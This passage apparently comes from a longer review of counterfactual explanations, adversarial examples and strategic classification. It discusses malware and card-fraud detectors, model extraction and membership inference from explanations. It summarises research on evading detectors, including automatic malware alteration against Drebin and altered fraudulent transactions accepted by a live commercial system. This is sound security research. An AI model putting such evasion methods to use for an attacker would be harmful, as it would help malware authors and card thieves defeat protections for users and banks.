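Freiesleben thinks several other ways of separating counterfactual explanations from adversarial examples only describe how people tend to use them. Verma and colleagues had separated them by purpose, since explainers want few, realistic changes, while attackers want changes that nobody notices. But an applicant might ask for a counterfactual to cheat, and an attacker might want a realistic change because it's harder to spot. Freiesleben rejects distance as a criterion for the same reason. He accepts that explanations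 point out changes and attacks hide them, but only as an observation about presentation, which leaves open whether the changed inputs themselves differ.

Several authors, including Browne and Swift, had also noted that counterfactual explanations mostly concern tables with a few meaningful features, while adversarial attacks mostly concern images with thousands of pixels. Freiesleben replies that the two uses increasingly overlap. One group has attacked tabular models by changing features that experts said didn't matter to the decision, and others have produced sensible counterfactual explanations for images.

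He does think the number of features affects how often the search finds errors. Training pictures cover only a tiny part of the possible arrangements of pixels, and pictures from different categories are usually far apart. The nearest input with a different verdict is therefore probably unlike anything in the training data, and the model's verdicts on such inputs are unreliable. Models that work on small tables tend to do better on unfamiliar cases, and a search that changes only one or two features is less likely to produce a strange combination. If this is right, a bank can't tell from its method alone whether it has produced a harmless explanation or an attack, because that depends on how accurate the detector is near the decision boundary.

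Freiesleben further distinguishes between changing a model's output and changing the world. In his example, a bank's model has learned that people with more pets tend to repay their loans. An applicant claims to have two more pets than she does and gets the loan, though nothing about her has changed. Raising her salary by €5,000 would be a real change, but by the time she managed it, it might no longer get her the loan. Similarly, an attack that works on a computer may fail in the physical world. Someone who designs a misleading handwritten digit on a computer to trick a postal service's sorting system still has to print it, and the printing or the camera may spoil the effect.

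His criterion only works if there is a true label to compare the verdict with, and he accepts that an input without one can't be an adversarial example. Browne and Swift observe that some decisions have no truth outside the algorithm. When a bank's model refuses a loan, for instance, the refusal itself determines the correct label. One could ask whether the applicant would have repaid, but the bank never finds out. Fraud is different because the cardholder either authorized the payment or didn't, whatever the detector decides. The criterion should therefore suit fraud detectors better than loan models.

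### Three ways to get an app cleared

Freiesleben's examples are loans and handwritten digits. Applying his criterion to detectors takes further analysis, which the invented cases below are meant to provide.

Suppose that in the Android app Drebin flagged with a total of 0.4, the feature worth 0.8 is code for sending text messages, the feature worth 0.5 is a web address the app contacts, and the feature worth −0.9 is a common software library.

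Suppose the app is malware that secretly sends texts to a premium-rate number owned by its author. The author switches the app to a new web address, for which Drebin has no weight. The total falls to −0.1 and Drebin labels the app benign, though it keeps running up people's phone bills. The new verdict is wrong, so the altered app is an adversarial example.

The author could instead delete the code that sends texts. That brings the total to −0.4, so Drebin clears the app again. If sending texts was the only harmful thing the app did, this verdict is correct and the app is not an adversarial example, even though the author's only aim was to get past the detector.

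Now suppose the app is a legitimate messaging app with the same three features, and Drebin flagged it by mistake. Its developer switches to a new web address, the total falls to −0.1, and Drebin clears it. The new verdict is correct, so this isn't an adversarial example either. MacKenzie, the engineer whose simulation program Microsoft's systems blocked, did something similar when he went back to an unsigned file.

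The three definitions that Diochnos and colleagues compared sort these cases differently:

| Change | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware gets a new web address | Adversarial | Adversarial | Adversarial |
| Malware loses its harmful part | Adversarial | Adversarial | Not adversarial |
| Honest app gets a new web address | Adversarial | Not adversarial | Not adversarial |

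Only the error-region column agrees with Freiesleben's criterion. It also seems right for a company that runs a detector, since the company has no reason to worry about an app that is now harmless.

However, researchers often can't use the error-region definition, because they usually don't have true labels for the changed inputs. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) notes this problem and uses the original input's label in its own measurements. (*Counterfactual Training* avoids true labels altogether by basing its definition on the size of the change.) In a malware experiment, using the original label means that an attack counts as successful even if it breaks the malware. Pierazzi and colleagues suspect that something like this happened in an earlier attack on Android detectors, which may have altered what the programs did and had a high failure rate among the altered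 apps.

Researchers who study malware evasion ask attackers to show that the altered program still does what the original did. No general method can decide whether two programs behave identically, so the researchers rely on tests, such as checking that both programs produce the same output from the same input. An altered program that passes has probably kept its true label, though the tests may miss some changes in behavior.

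Freiesleben's definition also leaves out one kind of attack. A criminal could start with a popular app that Drebin already clears and add harmful code without bringing the total up to zero. Drebin's verdict on the new app is wrong, but it hasn't changed, so the new app isn't an alternative to the old one and can't be an adversarial example in his sense. The error-region definition includes the new app. A counterfactual explanation would be less useful to this criminal, who wants the verdict to stay the same, because it describes how to change a verdict.

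### Same features, different true labels

The malware had the same features as the honest messaging app both before and after the switch to a new web address, so Drebin scored the two identically each time. Any explanation computed from those features will also be the same for both developers: "We would have cleared your app if it had not contacted this address." It can help the malware author evade the detector and the honest developer correct a false positive.

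Card payments have the same problem. If a customer on holiday and a thief with her card details try to buy the same camera and every feature matches, the detector and the explainer both have to treat the payments alike. *Counterfactuals Without Worlds* makes a related argument about explanations in general. A list of feature changes that would flip a classifier's verdict describes the model, but an institution that offers the list as recourse also has to say what could have been different, and for whom.

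No perfect classifier can exist for Drebin's features if malware and a benign app can share all of them, because any verdict will be wrong for one of the two. Freiesleben's argument still holds, because it needs only one possible model with counterfactuals and no adversarial examples to show that the two concepts differ, and a digit classifier could be that model. But training Drebin better on the same features would never make it perfect.

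Records with identical features sometimes have different labels in real data. Tolay (2026), in *Beyond Detection Accuracy*, checked 46.8 million records of network traffic from internet-connected devices, each with 39 features. Of the 21.1 million distinct combinations of feature values, 905 (about one in 23,000) occurred in both normal traffic and attacks. A combination that occurs only once can't have two labels, so a fairer rate is about one in 2,100, which counts only the 1.9 million combinations that occurred more than once.

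Some of the 905 may be labelling mistakes, but the figure may be higher for a detector in use. These attacks come from a benchmark of 33 known types, and presumably nobody designed them to match normal traffic in all 39 features, whereas someone trying to evade a detector would have good reason to try. Tolay removed the conflicting combinations before training and testing any models. This was sensible, but it means the models' accuracy scores don't cover the cases in which an explanation would be most ambiguous.

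### What the true label belongs to

Freiesleben's definition and those that Diochnos and colleagues compared all give each list of features at most one true label. This makes it unclear whether any of them can handle two apps that share a list but have different true labels.

One option is to give the shared list no true label, which Freiesleben allows for inputs on which experts disagree. But he also holds that an input without a true label can't be an adversarial example. The malware with the new web address would then not count as one, although it has evaded the detector and is still running up phone bills.

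Using the most common label doesn't work either. If 990 of 1,000 apps with the same features are benign, the shared label is benign, and Drebin counts as correct when it clears the ten malicious ones. An attacker who imitated benign apps perfectly would therefore never produce an adversarial example. Likewise, if 71 of 100 payments with the same features are fraudulent, the shared label is fraud, and flagging the 29 innocent customers no longer counts as a false positive.

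A probability would at least describe the situation accurately. A bank that knows 71% of such payments are fraudulent can weigh the cost of blocking them against the cost of letting them through. But the percentage doesn't establish whether a particular payment has evaded the detector, and it would change if thieves started to imitate these payments.

Freiesleben admits that he has not fully formalised misclassification, and he suggests using causes instead of labels. On this account, an attacker takes a correctly classified input and flips the verdict by changing something that doesn't causally affect the input's true class. Changing the web address fits, since the malware still sends expensive texts. Deleting the code that sends them doesn't fit, because that code made the app harmful. The honest app is also excluded, because Drebin had already misclassified it. The account classifies all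 three cases correctly, but only someone who already knows which of the two original apps was malware can apply it, and the two apps had identical features.

A better solution is to attach the true label to the file itself instead of its features, as Pierazzi and colleagues do when they describe attacks on real programs. The malware and the messaging app are different files, so each can have its own label, and the detector can be wrong about one and right about the other. Freiesleben's criterion then works for both apps if we make one small change and compare the verdict with the file's label instead of the label of its features.

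Even a file may not be enough to determine whether code is malicious. The National Security Archive's *Cyber Glossary* includes a US government definition of malicious code as code "intended to perform an unauthorized function" that will do damage. Intention and authorisation aren't part of a file. A company's IT department might install a remote-control program on an employee's laptop with her agreement, and a thief might install an identical copy to steal her passwords.

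*MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) collected skills for AI agents, which are packages of instructions that an agent can load to carry out a task. Among 7,539 distinct malicious skills, 34 had an exact copy that another record labeled benign. These conflicts might only mean that the sources disagreed, and the final benchmark excludes all 34. Still, they show that training a detector on such collections can involve the same file with both labels.

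For programs like the remote-control tool, the true label has to belong to a particular use, in which a certain person runs the program with or without permission. The same goes for payments. The criterion then gives sensible answers in all of these cases, but a bank can no longer apply it by looking at the features. Its explainer can find the closest payment that the detector would clear, but can't determine whether that payment would be an adversarial example, because this depends on who asked. The bank could collect more features to tell people apart, such as whether the cardholder's phone is near the shop. That would separate many thieves from many customers, but it wouldn't catch a thief who stole the phone along with the card.

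## Can attackers use counterfactual explanations to evade real detectors?

A counterfactual explanation lists feature changes, but an attacker must turn them into a program that runs or a payment that goes through. Researchers often skip this step. Pierazzi and colleagues counted more than 1,600 papers on adversarial machine learning from the six years before their study. Only about 40 focused on malware, and many of those changed the numbers that describe a program without changing the program itself.

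### From a list of features to a working program

According to Pierazzi and colleagues, an attack on a real program has to meet four conditions. The attacker must have a way to make the change. The changed program must still do its harmful work and look plausible to a person who inspects it. The change must also survive any clean-up that happens before the detector sees the program, such as the removal of code that never runs.

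Many counterfactual explanations do not easily meet the first condition. Malware authors often prefer to add code to a program, because removing code can break it. If the explanation is "We would have cleared this app if it had not contacted this address", the malware author would have to remove the contact with that address, and the app may not work without it.

Edits also tend to change features that the attacker wanted to leave alone. For example, new code may need a new permission or another software library. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features. If x is the original list of features, δ is the change the attacker wants and η is the side effects, the detector receives x + δ + η instead of x + δ.

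In the earlier Drebin example, a new web address brought the invented app's total down to −0.1. If that address only works with an extra permission that has a weight of 0.3, the total rises to 0.2 and Drebin flags the app again. Side effects can also lower the score, but for software the attacker usually can't calculate them in advance.

A counterfactual explanation is a rather fragile target because it lies just past the decision boundary. A small side effect in the wrong direction is enough to move the sample back across.

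Pierazzi and colleagues also prove when an attack on a real object is possible. A successful change to the object can exist only if a successful change exists in feature space, within the limits on how each feature can vary. If the attacker can also turn every permitted feature change into a real one, a successful attack is guaranteed to exist. People who attack image classifiers are close to this position because they can set each pixel separately, but malware authors are not. A counterfactual explanation that respects the limits shows a malware author that the first requirement is met for a particular file, but it doesn't help the author turn feature changes into real ones.

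Their own experiment got around the second requirement without any explanations. They collected about 170,000 Android apps, roughly a tenth of them malware, and trained both Drebin and a hardened version that spreads its weights more evenly over the features. Then they automatically added pieces of ordinary apps to the malware, allowing for the side effects of each piece, until the detector classified the app as harmless. Drebin had caught 5,330 of the malicious test apps and the hardened version 4,108. The attack succeeded on all of these, excluding the apps on which their code-editing tool crashed. Changing an app usually took less than 100 seconds.

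Their attacker knew every weight in the detector, which is far more than a counterfactual explanation would reveal. The result is closer to an upper limit on how much explanations could help a malware author than to an estimate. It also suggests that such an author has little need to find the smallest change that evades detection. The attack had to change more features to evade the hardened detector, but it succeeded just as reliably, and the finished apps looked about as ordinary as before by measures such as their size.

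Defenders can also mistake feature changes for real programs. *Counterfactual Training* trains models on altered lists of features. *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* (2022) tested a similar defense for Android malware and found that retraining a detector on feature-space attacks did not protect it against attacks on real apps, but retraining on real altered apps did help.

### What a payer can change

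Payments are easier to alter than programs because they contain no code that a change could break. A thief can choose a smaller amount or another shop. But the detector also uses features that the bank calculates from its records, such as the spending on the card over the past week.

Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, built this distinction into three existing attacks. They marked each field as editable or not, and restored the original value whenever an attack changed a field the user couldn't edit. They also corrected impossible values, for instance by rounding fractions in whole-number fields.

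The data Cartella and colleagues describe in detail is German Credit, the set of 1,000 loan applications from the earlier comparison of explanations and attacks, with the 300 rejected applications standing in for fraud. They trained an ensemble of decision trees and set a low threshold, flagging any application with a risk score above 0.192. On the test data, the model caught 82 bad applications, or 91% of them, but only 42.5% of the applications it flagged were bad. That means it flagged about 193 of the 300 test applications, a much larger share than a bank could flag among card payments.

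Every attack failed at first because the software treated a score below 0.5 as success and stopped while the applications were still well above the real threshold. With the right threshold, all three attacks succeeded on every application, and they still did after the corrections. The table gives the other results. "Checked fields" are the ten that the researchers assumed a human reviewer would look at, and the counts are totals for the whole attack.

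| Attack | Impossible values without corrections | Checked fields changed, ordinary distance | Checked fields changed, final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | 47.6% | 592 | 228 |
| HopSkipJump | 87.0% | 554 | 418 |
| ZOO | 1.6% | 159 | 153 |

The final version does not change uneditable fields and uses a distance that gives more weight to changes in checked fields. ZOO, which minimises a distance plus a penalty much as Wachter's method does, changed fewer than two checked fields per application.

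In one case ZOO changed a single answer. The applicant had a checking account with less than 200 marks, and the score fell from 0.275 to 0.127 when the application stated that there was no account. Sokol and Flach had found the same kind of flaw in their credit model, where hiding a small savings account was better than disclosing it.

The 100% success rate came from tests that gave the attacker a lot of freedom. Only four of the 20 fields were off limits: credit history, age, guarantors, and personal status and sex. The attacker could change the applicant's savings and time in their current job, both of which a lender can check. Some changes might also have made the loan safer. An applicant who asks for less money may be more likely to repay it, in which case approving the application wouldn't be a mistake.

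Treating every calculated feature of a card payment as fixed would also be wrong, because a thief can change some of them indirectly. A thief can't edit the amount spent on a card over the past hour, but can lower it by waiting. Changing one editable field can also change several calculated ones. Moving a purchase to the cardholder's home country changes the distance from home, and splitting a large purchase into several small ones raises the number of recent payments. *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (2023) carries each change through to the features calculated from it and trains fraud detectors on the results.

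Cartella and colleagues also tested the attack on a fraud detector in commercial use, but disclose almost nothing about it. They trained a substitute model, used it to alter 44 fraudulent transactions, and submitted these to the real system. It gave 35 of them a lower risk score than the originals and automatically accepted six of the 44 (13.6%). With so few attempts, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be from about 6% to 27%.

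Six accepted frauds out of 44 might still be profitable, depending on what happens after the other 38. The drop from 100% also gives a rough idea of how much less successful an attack is when the attacker works from a substitute, although the two tests used different data and models. A counterfactual explanation from the bank would come from the real detector and would already reflect the right threshold, which the first version of the attack got wrong. But the attackers in this study had no such explanation, so the study doesn't show how many more of the 44 frauds would have got through with one.

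### A counterfactual that seems to rule out evasion

Some authors present counterfactual explanations as evidence that evasion would be hard. In *Federated Temporal Attention Intelligence for Cyber-Resilient IoMT*, Haider, Shah and colleagues (2026) test an intrusion detector for networks of medical devices on a public dataset of attacks that flood a victim with traffic. In one type of attack, the attacker tricks internet time servers into sending the victim large replies to small requests.

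For one example of this attack, Haider and colleagues searched for the smallest change that would make the detector classify the traffic as benign. Four of the 61 features had to fall by 4.2 to 4.8 standard deviations each. They conclude that an attacker would have to cut the packet rate, the duration and the amount of data per packet by nearly a factor of ten, which would defeat the purpose of the attack. They also take the result to confirm that the detector relies on real signs of an attack rather than accidental patterns in the data.

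An attacker probably couldn't make this change as described. Many of the 61 features are statistics about the same packets, so an attacker can't alter four and leave the other 57 unchanged. If a connection lasts a tenth as long and sends packets at a tenth of the rate, it contains about a hundredth as many packets. If each packet also carries a tenth of the data, the total data falls to about a thousandth. As a side effect, every feature that counts packets or bytes falls too. The search was limited to cases resembling the training data, which should help a little, but the counterfactual may still describe traffic that couldn't exist.

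The factor of ten also depends on the original values. A drop of 4.2 to 4.8 standard deviations leaves a tenth of the original value only if that value was about 4.7 to 5.3 standard deviations above zero. The cut is proportionally smaller if the original value was higher, and the counterfactual duration is negative if the original value was smaller than the drop.

Even so, a connection carrying a thousandth of the data is a very weak attack. An attacker could try to compensate by opening many more connections, and the counterfactual can't rule that out because it covers only one short window of traffic.

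The claim about what the detector relies on has less support. Haider and colleagues used Growing Spheres, which tries random cases at increasing distances from the original until one gets a different verdict, then undoes as many of the feature changes as it can while keeping that verdict. This favours a few large changes. Four changes of this size add up to a straight-line distance of 8.4 to 9.6 standard deviations. Spread evenly over all 61 features, the same distance would be just over one standard deviation per feature. Whether such a change would fool the detector is unknown, but an attacker has no reason to prefer four large changes to many modest ones. The method also doesn't guarantee the smallest change, so it can give an upper limit on the distance needed for evasion but not a lower limit.

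The detector was also 99.98% confident about this example. Examples nearer the decision boundary would presumably need smaller changes, and an attacker could start from one of those.

Their second example suggests the opposite. The counterfactual changed five of 16 features to get some ransomware traffic classified as normal, including changing a half-open connection to a completed one. Haider and colleagues explain that ransomware often leaves connections half-open while it looks for targets. But completing a connection doesn't make ransomware harmless, so at least part of what the detector had learned was how the ransomware in the data happened to behave.

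The paper's results on flooding attacks are another reason to be careful with it. It reports that the detector put 99.66% of test cases in the right category but scored 0.666 on a standard measure of how well a detector separates categories, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. It attributes the difference to the difficulty of telling each of 16 categories from all the rest. However, a detector that gets nearly every case right, and is as confident as this one, should score close to 1.

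### Attacks that use the explanations themselves

None of the work described so far involves an attacker who uses explanations. Aditya Kuppa and Nhien-An Le-Khac studied such attacks on security classifiers in a 2021 article, which they later presented in a 2023 Signal Processing Society webinar, *Adversarial XAI methods in Cybersecurity*. Earlier research had mostly tried to improve explanations, define what makes a good one, or attack the programs that produce them. Kuppa and Le-Khac considered what an attacker could do with a counterfactual explanation that was working as intended. Their attacker sees only the classifier's answers and explanations, and uses them mainly to copy the classifier or to find out which records it was trained on.

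Neither of those is evasion, although a copy of a detector is useful for practising it. Most of the later work isn't about evasion either. Azam, Loukas and Panaousis (2026), in *Balancing Explainability Strength and Privacy in Counterfactual Explanations for Insider Threat Detection*, examine the sensitive information that explanations reveal when a company monitors its own staff. Mia and Pritom (2025), in *Explainable but Vulnerable*, study attackers who tamper with the explanations that security analysts see. This can mislead an analyst about a detector, but the attacker doesn't learn anything from the explanation.

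### Copying a detector

Model extraction means building a copy of a model from its answers to queries. Counterfactual explanations make this easier because they contain much more information than verdicts. A verdict shows which side of the decision boundary one case is on. The closest counterfactual adds a point on the boundary, or just past it, and implies that every case closer to the original than that point gets the original verdict.

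For a linear score, a single counterfactual can reveal the whole decision boundary. With straight-line distance, the shortest path from a flagged case to the boundary meets it at a right angle. The counterfactual therefore gives a point on the boundary and the direction perpendicular to it, which together determine the boundary. One unrounded explanation would be enough to reconstruct the boundary of the fraud score worked out earlier.

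An attacker who sees only verdicts can find a point on the boundary by testing a case halfway between a flagged case and a cleared one, then halving the interval again and again. Ten tests narrow it to about a thousandth of its original length. That gives a single point, though, and pinning down the boundary of a linear score takes as many suitably placed points as there are features. With 87 features, the number in the European bank's card-fraud detector, that would be about 870 tests instead of one explanation. (The bank's real detector is made of decision trees, so a single explanation would reveal only a small part of it.)

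Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, were the first to study this kind of attack. An attacker sends cases to a service, which returns a verdict and one or more counterfactuals for each. The attacker then trains a new model on both the original cases and the counterfactuals. Every query produces at least two labelled cases, one on each side of the boundary. With verdicts alone, an attacker might send hundreds of ordinary cases and get the same answer nearly every time.

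They tested the attack on census incomes, criminal records and credit defaults, and varied how much the attacker knew about the training data and the type of model. They report that the copies closely matched the originals even when the attacker could make only a few queries. On the census data, the copy followed the original's decision boundary better than a copy trained only on verdicts.

The main measure of success was fidelity, the share of cases on which the copy agrees with the original:

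fidelity = (number of cases with the same verdict) / (number of cases)

This is reasonable for census incomes but can be very misleading for fraud. The European bank's detector flags roughly 3,900 of 4.2 million payments a day. A copy that cleared every payment would have 99.9% fidelity but be useless to a thief, who needs it to match the detector on payments near the boundary. Those payments hardly affect the overall figure.

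The service in these experiments also explained every verdict, whereas banks don't normally tell customers why a payment went through. A thief would get explanations only for blocked payments, and each block could make a stolen card unusable.

The explanations people receive aren't always close to the boundary. Aïvodji and colleagues used DiCE, a program that tries to return several different counterfactuals. In one of their examples, the model predicts that a 33-year-old woman earns $50,000 or less. It would have predicted more if she had a doctorate, capital gains of $33,703 and a working week one hour shorter. This counterfactual is far from her actual case and isn't much help to her. It may also be well past the boundary, and it tells an attacker less about where the boundary is than a closest counterfactual would.

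Copies made this way also tend to put the boundary in the wrong place. The counterfactuals all lie close to the real boundary, while the original cases can be any distance from it on the other side. Suppose a bank flags every payment that scores above 0. A flagged payment scores 4, and its counterfactual scores just under 0. A model trained on these two may well put the boundary halfway between them, at about 2. A thief who relied on this copy would expect a payment that scores 1 to clear, but the bank would flag it.

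The DualCF attack (Wang, Qian and Miao, 2022) reduces this error. *XposedMIA* (Hamdache, Oksuz and colleagues, 2026) describes it as asking the service for a counterfactual of each counterfactual. In the example, the second counterfactual would be a payment that scores just above 0, and the point halfway between the two counterfactuals would be almost exactly on the true boundary. This takes an extra query each time, about a case the service has cleared, so the attack depends on the service explaining favourable verdicts too.

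Hamdache and colleagues also cite a later proof by Dissanayake and Dutta that an attacker with enough closest counterfactuals can approximate any convex boundary, meaning one that encloses a region without dents. A detector that flags several unrelated kinds of fraud is unlikely to have a convex boundary.

### Recognising the training data

The newest of these attacks uses counterfactuals for membership inference, or working out whether a given record was in a model's training data. For a medical model, this could reveal that someone was a patient. Membership inference matters less for evasion, although a malware author might want to know whether a security company already has a certain file.

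The method is more relevant than the goal, because it measures how far a case is from the boundary. Models often behave differently on the records they were trained on, which tend to lie further from the boundary than new ones. Hamdache and colleagues request one counterfactual per record and measure its distance from the original. They first calibrate the attack on records they already know to be in or out of the training set, to find the distance that best separates the two groups and which group has the larger distances. The main experiments used several hundred calibration records, but with Wachter's method, 60 gave nearly the same result.

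The table compares this with attacks that use only verdicts. Each figure is the share of records that the attack sorted correctly, and guessing would score 50%. The datasets contain shopping records, places people visited and hospital records.

| What the attacker gets for each record | Shopping | Places | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict | 69% | 66% | 65% |
| One counterfactual from Wachter's method | 92% | 80% | 76% |
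| One counterfactual from Growing Spheres | 95% | 80% | 82% |
| 10,000 verdicts | 87% | 89% | 80% |

The first three rows come from experiments by Hamdache and colleagues. The last row comes from an earlier study that used different models, so a gap of a few points between it and the others means little. But a single counterfactual did about as well as thousands of verdicts on two of the three datasets, and much better than a single verdict on all three.

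On a fourth dataset, again the census incomes, every version of the attack was correct between 49% and 51% of the time, which is close to guessing. This dataset has only 14 features, and its model treated new records much like the ones it had trained on. A detector that generalises this well would reveal little about its training data, but its counterfactuals would still show where the boundary is, which is what matters for evasion.

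Attackers can also learn from a missing explanation. On the hospital data, Growing Spheres found a counterfactual for 96% of the new records but only 78% of the training records, probably because the training records were further from the boundary and the search stopped before reaching it. If a bank cannot offer a counterfactual for a blocked payment, a thief can guess that the payment was far from acceptable and abandon that approach.

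Hamdache and colleagues describe another study, in which Ezzeddine and colleagues compared an attack with and without counterfactuals. Adding counterfactuals raised the attack's success rate from about 58% to 77% on recordings of brain activity. Neither study included malware or fraud.

### What an explanation adds for someone who can test the detector

An explanation mostly saves time for an attacker who can test the detector without limit, because that attacker can find counterfactuals without help. Growing Spheres, for example, needs only the detector's verdicts. The Boundary and HopSkipJump attacks that Cartella and colleagues adapted also need only verdicts, and they succeeded on every loan application.

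An explanation can spare an attacker many queries. LIME, which explains a verdict by fitting a simple linear model around it, tests 5,000 altered versions of a case by default. The service provider does all of this on its own computers, and Hamdache and colleagues count it as a single query because the attacker asked only once. Limits on how many queries a customer can make therefore protect less than they appear to if each answer comes with an explanation.

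How much this matters depends on how many times an attacker can test the detector. Someone who has bought an antivirus program can often test files on their own computer as many times as they like, but a card thief gets only a few attempts before the bank blocks the card. If explanations help attackers evade detectors, they should help the thief more than the malware author.

Explanations can also reveal things an attacker can't learn by testing. An attacker outside the bank can test only with real payments, and must change several features at once to make them. The bank's explainer can change just one. It also identifies that feature, which the attacker may never have thought of. MacKenzie had to work out for himself why Microsoft's systems blocked his simulation program.

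None of these studies directly measured how much counterfactual explanations help attackers evade detectors. A direct test would give two groups of attackers the same detector and the same number of attempts, provide explanations to only one group, and count the working malicious programs or fraudulent payments that each group got through. Pierazzi and colleagues produced working programs, but their attacker already knew the detector's weights. Cartella and colleagues got fraudulent transactions past a live system without an explanation from it. Attackers did receive explanations in the studies by Aïvodji and colleagues and by Hamdache and colleagues, but they were trying to copy models or identify training records.

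## When is acting on an explanation gaming, and when is it improvement?

A rejected loan applicant who learns that a higher income would have got her the loan can find a better-paid job, or she can exaggerate her income on the next form. The bank's model may approve her either way, but only the better job makes her more likely to repay. Gaming means changing features to get a better decision without changing the true label, while improvement also changes the true label for the better. Researchers developed these ideas mostly for loans, hiring and school admissions, and the ideas don't fit fraud and malware as well.

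### A game between a bank and its customers

Strategic classification is the study of classifiers whose subjects spend money or effort to change their features and get a better verdict. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes it as a game in which an institution publishes its classifier, and then each person, knowing it, decides whether and how to change their features. Its opening example is a school that favours applicants whose parents own many books, because such children tend to do well. Parents who know this can improve their child's chances by buying books that nobody reads.

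A person with features x chooses the new features x′ that make this as large as possible:

f(x′) − c(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the verdict, +1 if favourable and −1 if not, and c(x, x′) is the cost of the change. Turning a bad verdict into a good one is therefore worth 2, so a person will do it only if the lowest-cost way costs less than 2. If distance is measured by cost, this lowest-cost change is also the closest counterfactual, so a counterfactual explanation can show people their best move in this game.

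Suppose a bank flags any account with a fraud score above 0, and that all of those accounts are fraudulent and all the others are honest. The bank would make no mistakes if nobody responded to the rule. But suppose lowering the score costs 1 per point and being cleared is worth 2 to a fraudster. A fraudster who scores 1.5 then gains by paying 1.5 to reach 0. Every fraudster with a score below 2 will pay to reach 0, and the bank will clear them all.

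The bank can stop this by moving the threshold to −2:

| Original score | Threshold of 0 | Threshold of −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (fraudster) | Does nothing, flagged | Does nothing, flagged |
| 1.5 (fraudster) | Pays 1.5, cleared | Does nothing, flagged |
| −0.5 (honest) | Does nothing, cleared | Pays 1.5, cleared |
| −3 (honest) | Does nothing, cleared | Does nothing, cleared |

The verdicts are right again, but honest customers between −2 and 0 now have to pay for something they used to get for free. (A customer at exactly 0 would have to pay the full 2. She gains nothing by it, so she does nothing and the bank flags her.)

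The game assumes everyone knows the classifier. If the threshold is 0 and fraudsters first had to spend 1 to find out what to change, only those with scores below 1 would make the change. An explanation removes that expense, so fraudsters with scores between 1 and 2 would make it too.

Hardt and colleagues prove that for a broad class of cost functions, an institution can efficiently learn a nearly optimal classifier from labelled examples. When the cost of a change is a weighted sum over the features, their classifier uses the same weights, so features that are harder to change count for more. Their method then chooses the threshold that would make the fewest mistakes after people respond. For arbitrary cost functions, no efficient algorithm can reliably get very close to the best classifier, again assuming that P ≠ NP.

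The researchers tested the method on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They meant the cost of a change to reflect the revenue a spammer would lose. They made removing web addresses ten times as costly as adding words, relative to how much each feature varied, because a spam message without its link is useless. The method was more accurate than a standard classifier even with a small amount of gaming and with substantial errors in the assumed costs. However, the researchers simulated the gaming and call their cost figures "rather arbitrary", so the test provides little evidence of what real spammers would do.

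They hoped that a classifier designed this way could sometimes perform as well when public as others do when secret, but accepted that the analysis might sometimes show that secrecy is necessary.

### Who pays for a stricter threshold

*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) defines a classifier's social burden as the average minimum cost of getting a favourable verdict, taken over everyone who deserves one. Suppose four honest customers have scores of −3, −1.5, −1 and −0.5. With the threshold at 0, none of them incurs any cost. With the threshold at −2, their costs are 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5, so the social burden is 0.75.

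Milli and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the trade-off between accuracy and social burden is unavoidable. As the threshold gets stricter, accuracy rises to a peak and then falls, while the social burden never falls. Once people have responded, any threshold more accurate than the ordinary one also has a higher social burden. Earlier research had mostly studied either the ordinary threshold or the most accurate one. Milli and colleagues recommend considering the thresholds in between.

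The burden can also be unequal. Suppose small software developers pay three times as much as large companies for the same change, but are otherwise similar. If the burden on large companies is 0.75, the burden on small developers is 2.25, and a stricter threshold widens the gap. Groups can also differ in their scores. In a sample of 301,536 American credit scores, Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs. A stricter threshold would burden these Black borrowers more, even if raising a score by one point were equally hard for everyone.

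The proof assumes that two changes are equally difficult to make if they have the same effect on how likely a person appears to deserve a favourable verdict. This is a strong assumption for detectors. MacKenzie, whose program Microsoft's systems blocked, could drop his home-made certificate far more easily than he could redesign how the program started, whichever change did more for its reputation. The theorem doesn't cover cases like his, though a stricter detector may still burden honest people.

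People also learn how a classifier works only gradually. Milli and colleagues mention romance authors who used private chat groups to exchange tips on gaming Amazon's book recommendations. The researchers suggest that an institution could start with the ordinary threshold and tighten it over time. If every rejected person received an explanation, such chat groups would have much more to exchange, and the institution might have to tighten the threshold sooner.

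### Changes that act on a cause

In the game described by Hardt and colleagues, people cannot change their true labels. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) drops this assumption by separating features that affect the true outcome from features that are only correlated with it. For example, a loan applicant who pays off her debts really is a safer borrower.

*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) defines gaming and improvement in terms of causes. Its example is a company that favours job applicants who contribute to open-source software. Applicants who find this out contribute more. If contributing makes people better engineers, these applicants have improved. If good engineers just tend to contribute more, the extra work leaves the applicants' skill unchanged and they have only gamed the classifier. The company's records could look the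 same in both cases.

They measure the improvement that a classifier f encourages as

I(f) = E[Y after people respond to f] − E[Y]

where Y is the true label and E stands for the average over the population. If I(f) is above zero, the classifier encourages improvement. Otherwise they say that it encourages gaming. Because this is an average, a classifier can encourage improvement overall while many individuals game it. A classifier that nobody responds to falls under gaming, which is a little odd.

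Miller and colleagues show that an institution can encourage improvement without limiting itself to features that cause the true label. A test score reflects skill without causing it, but an employer who looks only at test scores may still get applicants to study, if studying makes the score easier to raise. Whether people improve or game the system depends on how difficult each change is, as well as on which features cause the label.

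Their main theorem is that designing classifiers to encourage improvement requires causal knowledge. Suppose someone had a procedure that could always find such a classifier, or report that none exists. They could then use it to work out whether A causes B or B causes A, for any two directly linked variables. They would treat B as the true label and make it too expensive for people to change anything except A. If A causes B, some change to A will raise B, so the procedure finds a classifier that rewards this change. If B causes A, changing A does nothing to B and the procedure reports failure. (The proof assumes that some change to a cause will always raise its effect on average.)

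Records alone often can't show which of two things causes the other, so they can't be enough to design the classifier either. For instance, the bank whose model favoured pet owners can't tell from its records whether looking after pets makes people more reliable or reliable people are more likely to keep pets. An experiment might settle the question, and Miller and colleagues stress that they haven't shown the problem to be unsolvable.

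### Recourse that aims at improvement

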